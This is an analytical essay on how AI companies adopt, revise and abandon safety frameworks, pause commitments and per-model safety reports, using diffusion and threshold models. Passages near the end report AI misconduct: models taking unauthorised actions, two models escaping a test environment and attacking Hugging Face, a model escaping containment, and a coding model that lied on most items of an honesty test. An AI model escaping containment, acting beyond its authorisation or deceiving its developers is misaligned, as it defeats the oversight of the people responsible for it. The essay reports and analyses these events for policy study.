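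Of the ten companies, Mistral comes closest to being an objector. After the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine developers, the company replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the ranking penalises open-source work. It argued that businesses that download its models can build in controls suited to their own circumstances. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that "Open, independently scrutinized models are the check on that concentration of power." Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had similarly argued that July that security comes from openness rather than barriers, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). A month later, Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

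The complaint has some merit as a criticism of the index, because one indicator is how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which is much harder once users have the weights. It is a weaker reason not to publish a framework. A company can't recall weights after releasing them, so an open-weight developer has a greater need for a policy on deciding whether to release them. Controls added by a business customer also don't restrain someone who downloads the model to misuse it. DeepSeek has now combined a framework with a commitment to open weights, and Mistral itself promised a framework in Seoul, so Mistral seems to object to the ranking rather than to frameworks as such.

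The institute's reviewers thought the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and called it "complete passivity" to leave the existential risks of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance. The best argument for this view is that developers learn of new dangers before regulators do. MiniMax found in its own tests that M4 could break published cryptographic schemes and attack the company's infrastructure, and a regulator could hardly have written a rule for that model before MiniMax knew what it could do.

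However, a company can't cancel a regulation. The same index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened voluntary promises, so a passive company under a strict regulator might end up safer than an active one with a policy it can rewrite. Whether that describes China depends on how demanding its rules for frontier risks become, and CAICT's anonymous results make this hard to judge. According to Axios, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less evidence about them.

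### Which companies belong in the denominator

An adoption rate needs a population, and the choice matters more here than any recent change in the number of frameworks.

| Population | With a framework | Companies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| The first sixteen Seoul signatories | 10 | 16 | 63% |
| Seoul signatories without Inflection | 12 | 19 | 63% |
| Seoul signatories, with IBM and Samsung as adopters | 14 | 20 | 70% |
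| Seoul signatories plus Alibaba and DeepSeek | 13 | 22 | 59% |
| The nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index | 6 | 9 | 67% |
| Signatories of either the Seoul or the Chinese commitments | 13 | 34 | 38% |
| Signatories of the Chinese commitments | 1 | 17 | 6% |

The last two rows are minimums, because they count only DeepSeek's framework and those on METR's list, and another Chinese signatory may have published one.

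Most of the adoption rates lie between 59 and 70 percent, but the rate is lower when the Chinese companies are included as a group. Among the Seoul signatories, uptake passed Rogers's takeoff range long ago and has been flat since February 2025, as expected near a ceiling. Among the Chinese signatories, uptake is 6 percent, which is below that range, and may only be starting. DeepSeek is an early adopter among the Chinese companies but the thirteenth company to publish a framework when counted with the Seoul signatories.

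It would be better to measure adoption among companies able to build frontier models than among signatories, because frameworks are meant for companies with that ability. One way to identify them is by training compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, and all four developers have frameworks. But more companies cross a fixed threshold each year as training runs grow, so the adoption rate could fall even if no company withdraws its framework.

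### What "laggard" assumes

Rogers attributed his field's pro-innovation bias partly to funding, since the agencies that paid for diffusion research were often promoting the innovation being studied. Similarly, the groups that track AI companies' safety practices also promote those practices. METR proposed safety frameworks and keeps the list of companies that have adopted them, while the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger safeguards and grades companies on having them. As a result, a company that manages risk another way appears in their records mainly as lacking a framework, even if the records are accurate.

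The farmer who refused chemicals to protect his earthworms had a reason for refusing and another way to farm. Few of the ten companies have shown that they have both. Alibaba's case is debatable, because it follows a national scheme and never agreed to do more, and calling it late assumes that it should have adopted the Western practice. The Technology Innovation Institute has no framework on METR's list and no known alternative.

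The Seoul signatories promised a framework by February 2025. Those that build frontier models and have no framework missed a deadline they accepted, so calling them late does not depend on the theory's bias.

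## The promise to pause, and why early adopters withdrew it

METR compared the twelve published safety frameworks in December 2025 and found that eight set conditions under which the company would halt development. Keeping that promise could put a company at a greater disadvantage than anything else in its framework, because its competitors could go on training models while it waited. In February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to make the promise, withdrew it.

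### The wording before and after

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage stating that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models become too capable for the precautions in place.

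The promise to pause always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, shows how that exception widened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would also press the US government to regulate.

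A company can also avoid a pause by narrowing what its safeguards have to achieve. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from many people getting past a model's safeguards, which did not require stealing the model.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the most demanding safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own. An appendix keeps a promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

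- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

In April 2026, version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, according to Anthropic's version log (2026). The statement permits pausing, which the company could already do.

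OpenAI's wording on pausing became firmer in some ways and weaker in others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, rated each model's risk from low to critical, before and after safeguards. OpenAI would continue developing a model only if its rating after safeguards was "high" or lower, and it described pausing as a last resort that might prove necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the ratings with capability thresholds. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

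This is blunter than the 2023 text, but according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the same revision added a provision letting OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as strengthening the requirements. A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* thought the new version was better organised but not much of a commitment, because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

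Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind could either put a model on hold or add other safeguards. In its February 2025 revision, the company said its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised in its framework, published the same month, to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

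| Date | Developer | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | may loosen restrictions if a reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | may lower safeguards if a rival is passing a danger threshold without equivalent protection |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | may not apply its protocols if others do not adopt similar ones |
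| April 2025 | OpenAI | may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful |

METR had suggested an exception of this kind when it proposed safety frameworks in 2023, but its version required a company using the exception to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

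### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that one-sided commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) also reports his argument that the company has to stay relevant to influence safety standards. The policy itself describes the risk that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

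Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave competition less prominence. He had helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) attributes the change mainly to "learning from design flaws", and three of the flaws he describes would matter even to a company with few rivals.

One reason is that the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this state of uncertainty. A company that paused during it would have little evidence to show governments or competitors,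 and he thinks most people would see the pause as a false alarm.

Another explanation is that Anthropic could not have put the next level of safeguards in place in time. The old policy implied that models somewhat more capable than today's would need protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought such models reasonably likely within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, possibly for years. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

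Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, its own policy would require it to stop, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model had not. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure himself.

He does credit the old policy with a partial success. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required teams across the company to cooperate, and he doubts it would have managed this without a published goal. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he thinks the goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable. Version 3.0 therefore replaces the promise to pause with a published list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and with Risk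 Reports every three to six months. The goals aren't binding, and he relies on embarrassment and poor performance reviews to make people meet them.

The distortion argument is harder to dismiss than the competitive one because it concerns the quality of the evidence everyone else relies on. But Anthropic had another possible remedy besides removing the penalty, which was to let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 requires outside review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances, although a later revision lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request such a review.

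### What the critics answered

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of safety frameworks. He wanted them to push companies towards better safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. He accepts that Anthropic let people think it had tied itself to the mast. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said that Anthropic employees had used the same image more than a dozen times to assure him that this commitment, unlike vaguer ones, was firm. The commenter concluded that a promise isn't real if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes.

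Other commenters had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but they saw deleting the rule that made them compulsory as different. One said the deletion broke a meaningful promise, on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, and that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

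Karnofsky also treats weak public support for slowing AI as a fact the company has to adapt to. One commenter objected that a leading developer helps to shape that support, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have said publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Another complained that few people in the discussion had mentioned how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make from its growth. The financial interest is real, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons are wrong. Karnofsky's account of the grey zone, in particular, can be checked against the evidence Anthropic publishes.

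Williams and Freund began as critics and ended closer to Karnofsky's view. They think Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the exception when it became inconvenient, or drop the promise openly, which they prefer. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. However, they think it could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, and that by its own logic it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

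Their main worry is that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in exchange. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the same reaction among people who follow the industry closely, who ask why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

### Weakening or learning

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found a median score of 18 percent. They also looked at how revisions had changed the scores. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a mark, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a reader can trace a lower mark to the words that caused it.

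| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to have become weaker or less specific without clear justification. They are cautious about interpreting this, because when a company doesn't list and explain its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has adapted its policy sensibly or backed out of it. Rogers had the same difficulty with re-invention.

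A fixed limit would help, because readers would notice if a company raised it. In the study's ideal framework, a company states how much risk it will accept, chooses measurable signs of danger and of adequate safeguards, and pauses if the safeguards fall short. But all twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. Words like "severe" and "acceptable" can stay in a document for years while the company applies them more and more loosely.

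Several of the companies measure risk relative to competitors, as OpenAI's 2025 exception does. If a dangerous system is already on the market, another one may add little danger. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards decline across the industry, since developers can use each release to justify the next.

Anthropic's revision is easier to judge than most because the company explained it at length. Some of its reasons were things it had learned since 2023, such as how ambiguous its tests for biological risk would be. But it also cited competition, and METR's proposal had already described careful companies slowing down while careless ones rushed ahead, so Anthropic did not need two and a half years of experience to recognize that problem. The revision therefore seems to reflect partly what the company learned and partly a decision that the promise had become too great a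 competitive disadvantage.

### Did late adopters abandon most?

The fourth prediction was that abandonment would be concentrated among late adopters, but the only outright withdrawal came from the earliest adopter. Four of the five developers that published frameworks by July 2024 had promised to halt development, and one of those four has withdrawn the promise. Four of the seven that published in February 2025 had made the same promise, and none is known to have withdrawn it.

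The prediction still fails when weaker forms of backsliding are counted. The Future of Life Institute's index covers five of the twelve companies. It reports weakened promises at all three early publishers it covers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and at one of the two later ones (Meta, but not xAI). Five of the other seven companies had never revised their frameworks by September 2026, so any promises they made remain in writing.

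Some of the difference is due to time. Anthropic withdrew its promise after 29 months, while the developers that published in February 2025 have had theirs for only 22. Anthropic's promise was also still in place after 22 months, in July 2025.

The early adopters had also promised more. Anthropic had the highest score on the strict scale and the most detailed rules for when to stop. Cohere, which scored lowest, set no thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, so it had no promise to pause that it could withdraw. Counting withdrawals therefore makes companies with ambitious policies look unreliable.

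Perhaps the most important difference is how close each company is to having to pause. A promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability does not yet restrict a company whose models are far below it. Anthropic's leaders expected to reach the next level within two years. The companies that wrote the first frameworks were also among those building the most capable models, so they were the first to face the prospect of having to pause.

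This is nearly the opposite of what Rogers found among farmers, whose late adopters lacked the money to keep using an innovation, whereas Anthropic had just raised $30 billion. It fits better with the research on online services, in which early adopters left because they had found a replacement. Karnofsky prefers the Roadmap and Risk Reports to what they replaced. But he was also disenchanted with the old policy, so early and late adopters' motives can't be neatly separated here either.

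### Four companies and their thresholds

Whether one withdrawal leads to others depends on how many developers must withdraw before each remaining one follows, which adoption dates don't record. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why this number matters in a 1978 model of riots and other collective behaviour, in which each person joins once the number of others who have joined reaches that person's threshold.

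Suppose that company A will keep a pause promise whatever the others do, B will keep it only if at least one other company does, C only if at least two others do, and D only if at least three others do. One company decides each quarter, in alphabetical order. A promises first, and each later company joins because enough others already have. The number of adopters rises by one each quarter, from 1 to 4.

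Now A withdraws for a reason unrelated to the other companies' choices, such as a larger expected loss from pausing. Each remaining company sees two others still committed. D needs three, so it leaves. C then sees only B but needs two, so it leaves as well. B needs one and sees none, so it also leaves, and no company remains committed.

If the thresholds are instead 0, 0, 1 and 2, the number of adopters still rises from 1 to 4, with one decision per quarter. But when A withdraws, B, C and D all stay. B needs no other adopters, C needs one and D needs two, and C and D each still see two. The adoption curve is the same in both cases, so nobody could have used it to predict which outcome would follow.

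| First company to withdraw | Companies left, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 | Companies left, thresholds 0, 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

In the fragile group, the damage depends on which member leaves first. The practice ends if A leaves, but the others are unaffected if D does. In the model, late adopters also have a reason to leave other than poverty or lack of skill. They joined because others had, so they are the most sensitive to others' departure. The fourth prediction could therefore look wrong when a pioneer withdraws but right a year later, after its followers have left.

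Real companies don't publish their thresholds, and their thresholds can change. Anthropic looked like company A in 2023, when it was the first to promise to pause. Its 2026 appendix sets the threshold at every relevant competitor for cases in which Anthropic has no clear lead. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's clauses show that they also consider what other companies do, but not how many companies it would take to change their decisions. OpenAI's instruction to halt at the Critical level remained in place for at least several months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, so the companies did not all abandon their commitments immediately.

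### The pauses of summer 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of this kind of policy. That view was tested on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the announcement may be the first commitment by a leading developer to slow one of its own models because of such concerns.

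OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller runs and looked for better evidence that the models behaved as intended. It had also tightened security and extended its monitoring, which added roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the monitored activity.

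It is less clear that OpenAI was keeping its promise. The announcement cites the Critical threshold but also the breach at Hugging Face, and doesn't mention the instruction to halt. Some training of Astra continued under the new security rules. One could argue that no halt was required, either because OpenAI had found only that Astra *might* be Critical or because the new rules were the safeguards it had been waiting for. This is Karnofsky's grey zone again, though OpenAI did slow down, at what it called great cost. A two-week pause is also much shorter than the several-year pause Karnofsky feared, so his forecast has not clearly failed.

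Anthropic also paused some training, six months after withdrawing its promise to pause. When OpenAI announced its own pause, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. It had also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of those models. It took these steps because its models had taken unauthorised actions in a set of incidents disclosed in July.

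At both companies, a frightening event seems to have led to a pause when years of written thresholds had not, which fits Rogers's idea of a cue to action well. Anthropic's case also shows that a company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders learned of the pause only when the company chose to tell them. OpenAI paused training again in September after a model escaped from a restricted environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company was already rewriting its framework by then, so the instruction to halt may be changed or dropped.

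### Proposals to slow down together

The incidents also prompted an open letter in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. According to Fudan University, an Anthropic report also proposed, within strict limits, that the leading laboratories coordinate a slowdown or pause to allow time for safety work.

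The threshold model suggests why companies that won't pause alone might agree to this. If A's threshold rises from 0 to 3, roughly the change Anthropic made in its appendix, and the others stay at 1, 2 and 3, every company is waiting for at least one other. Nobody will start if nobody is already keeping the promise. But if all four start at once, each sees three others keeping it, so all four continue. The companies' preferences are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on where they start.

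Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's rewrite in similar terms. Under the old policy, the company started with strong safeguards and would lower them if others did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if others raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Both rules can produce the same result when every company is careful, but if all of them follow the new rule, something has to prompt the first one to raise its safeguards.

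An agreement among these four would also be fragile. With thresholds of 3, 1, 2 and 3, any single departure would lead the rest to leave. A mistaken belief that somebody had left would have the same effect, which is a reason to take verification seriously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* calls for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Lawfulness matters because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions.

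Karnofsky doubts that the race is a coordination problem. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would use a pause by others to catch up. In the model, such a company has no threshold, because no number of careful competitors would persuade it to join. One such company is enough to stop Anthropic's condition about its competitors from ever being met, and probably only a law would change that company's behaviour.

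Amodei moved in that direction in November 2026 with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that the government have the power to block risky training, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. None of the four steps in September's White House accord is a promise to pause.

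## Testing and reporting on each new model

A safety framework stays in force until the company changes or withdraws it, so a developer that publishes one and then does nothing still counts as an adopter. But a safety report covers a single model, so the developer has to run the tests and write up the results again for every release, and it could skip or delay the work each time.

If a company reports on each release with probability 0.9, whatever it did last time, it has a $0.9^7$, or about 48 percent, chance of reporting on seven releases in a row. To raise that chance to 90 percent, it would need to report about 98.5 percent of the time. Seven releases can take as little as half a year. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online catalogue of the documents that developers publish with their models, lists seven for Anthropic between April and September 2026.

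Companies that release models often also have their first lapse sooner. At the same probability of 0.9 per release, a company with two releases a year has an 81 percent chance of a year without a lapse, while a company with eight has a 43 percent chance. Real lapses probably aren't independent, though. A company that won't launch a model without a report will rarely miss one, and a company that has skipped a report without consequences may find the next one easier to skip.

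### Companies that report and models with reports

The same behaviour can look like near-universal adoption or near-universal failure, depending on the measure. The table gives the average result for companies with seven releases each.

| Chance of reporting on each release | Companies that have ever reported | Models with a report | Companies with an unbroken record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | nearly 100% | 90% | 48% |
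| 50% | 99% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 52% | 10% | nearly 0% |

The share of models with a report is a better measure of stalling and backsliding than the number of companies that have ever reported, because the share can fall from one month to the next. A company that has reported once is counted whatever it does later, so the number of companies will rise and level off but never fall.

Chinese developers look more like the bottom row of the table. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 of the models had a published safety result of their own, and only nine had one by launch. Adoption by model is therefore below 4 percent, even if all nine companies have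 published at least one result and adoption by company is 100 percent. The count is harsh because it includes models released before any of the pledges existed and leaves out tests that companies kept private or whose results were anonymised, as most of CAICT's were.

Western developers do better, but many also report late or not at all. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on what they disclosed about their main model. Twelve published tests of the model's capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested its risks before release and published the results at release. Good capability scores help sell a model, while an account of its risks could help someone suing the developer.

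Most diffusion research covers things people adopt once. *Understanding Diffusion of Recurrent Innovations* (Lin, 2021) studied app updates, which users have to adopt again with each version, using ten months of data on 17 million Android users. People who were new to an app took up each version roughly along Rogers's bell curve, while people who already had the app mostly updated within days, without the usual slow start. The number of people using a version peaked when its successor came out and then declined, so a single version may never show an S-curve. Use of the app as a whole needn't follow one either, because some versions appeal to more people than others.

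Lin also found three kinds of user who have no place in Rogers's scheme:

- **Subscribers** take up each new version promptly. They made up more than a fifth of the adopters of 57 percent of versions.
- **Preservers** stay on an old version. They passed the same mark for about 90 percent of versions.
- **Retro-adopters** return to an older version after trying a newer one. They passed it for only 0.5 percent.

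A developer that reports on every launch resembles a subscriber, and one that relies on an old report for a new model resembles a preserver. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, falls between the two because it is a new document for GPT-5.2 but describes the model's safety measures as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. That is reasonable if the models are similar. But an old safety report may be wrong about a new model, whereas an old version of an app still works for the person who keeps it.

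### Four lapses and the companies' replies

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card for it in April, explaining that the first release was experimental. This is a weak excuse, because people were already using the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes both the model card and the fuller technical report as significantly delayed, and notes that British lawmakers took up the matter because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Google eventually published both, so this lapse was a late report.

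The Midas Project, for which Gallagher writes, reported the other three lapses. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that set an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say things it doesn't believe. One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent, since it can act as well as talk. The release breached the limit as she describes it.

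xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. A developer that knows the exact pass mark can work towards it, so a score of 49 is weak evidence that the model is honest in general. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which would explain how a model with a score of 71.9 reached the public.

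Google's second lapse involved Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. It later said that it had also done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

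A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, which is plausible but unproven. If so, people used a frontier model for seven days while Google referred them to tests of its predecessor. Either way, no report on the updated system existed at launch, so it was missing, though a more generous reader could call it a week late.

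OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with a report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. The company treated the model as its first with High capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The safeguards described in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* target misuse by customers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

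OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

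Gallagher notes that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, an important safeguard therefore depends on a capability the company cannot reliably measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the original wording was unambiguous. No outside body existed to settle the dispute before launch, so the fairest label is "reinterpreted".

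The question came up again in July, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, reportedly operating independently for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, who asked where the safeguards were now that the models clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI promised a technical report after a review but did not tell Nolan whether the models had crossed the framework's highest threshold.

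| Release | Date | Company's reply | Kind of lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | the first release was experimental | late |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | the limit does not cover coding models | breached |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | February 2026 | tests of Gemini 3 Pro still apply | missing |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | the safeguards also require long-range autonomy | reinterpreted |

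In all four cases the company accepted that it had a rule but argued that the release fell outside it. When a practice recurs with each new model, a company can make that argument at every launch, because someone has to decide each time whether the model is a release, an update or an experiment. A company can gradually abandon the practice this way without ever announcing it.

Google and OpenAI account for three of the four lapses, and both were among the first three companies to publish frameworks. That doesn't fit the prediction that abandonment is concentrated among late adopters, but four cases are too few to estimate a rate for either group. Google and OpenAI release many models, and watchdogs follow them closely. Disclosure also makes lapses easier to catch. Some of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own safety report, in which the company conceded that its measures might not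 appear to meet the framework's standard.

### Releases since the summer of 2026

The lapses of early 2026 did not lead to a general collapse in reporting. In one week around the start of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released five models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. All five are in Free Systems' catalogue. Fourteen of its 28 entries date from July 2026 or later, and they come from eight developers, including xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

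Meta's record has improved in at least one respect. It published no technical report for Llama 4 in 2025, but three of its models from August and September 2026 are in the catalogue, though a model card may contain much less than a technical report. The catalogue lists only models that have documents, so we can't use it to count the releases without them or calculate an adoption rate.

Even when developers publish a document, readers may not be able to use it to compare models. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) write in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that most models now come with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations and technical reports. But developers often test different things, and when they use the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers of frontier models rarely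 report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

The practice has also spread to a new kind of product. In November 2026 OpenAI published a model card with its new classifier for detecting images of child sexual abuse. Online platforms had relied on a handful of such classifiers, and the makers had published almost nothing about how well these worked. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, say that those makers had been reluctant to be the first to publish. OpenAI's card gives platforms the information they need to use the classifier well, and its competitors can no longer use that excuse.

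Even reports published at launch don't cover the time when only the developer has the model. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so a launch-day report would have come too late. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely, rather than afterwards. A company that followed this advice would have to carry out evaluations even more often, since it builds more models than it releases.

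### Who else tests the model

Outside testing could settle some of the disputes over these releases if it happens before launch and the testers can say what they found. In 2025, only five of the thirteen developers that Wan and colleagues scored named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among the eight that did not. Only IBM published the code and prompts others would need to repeat its risk evaluation.

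There have been some signs of improvement since then. By July 2026 OpenAI had taken the lead on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index, helped by its use of a diverse range of outside testers. But OpenAI was already one of the five companies that named their testers, so its progress doesn't show that the practice is spreading. In December 2025 the institute's reviewers had complained that outside reviewers were not truly "independent", and using more of them does not solve that problem. The White House accord also does not require its outside auditors to examine a model before its release.

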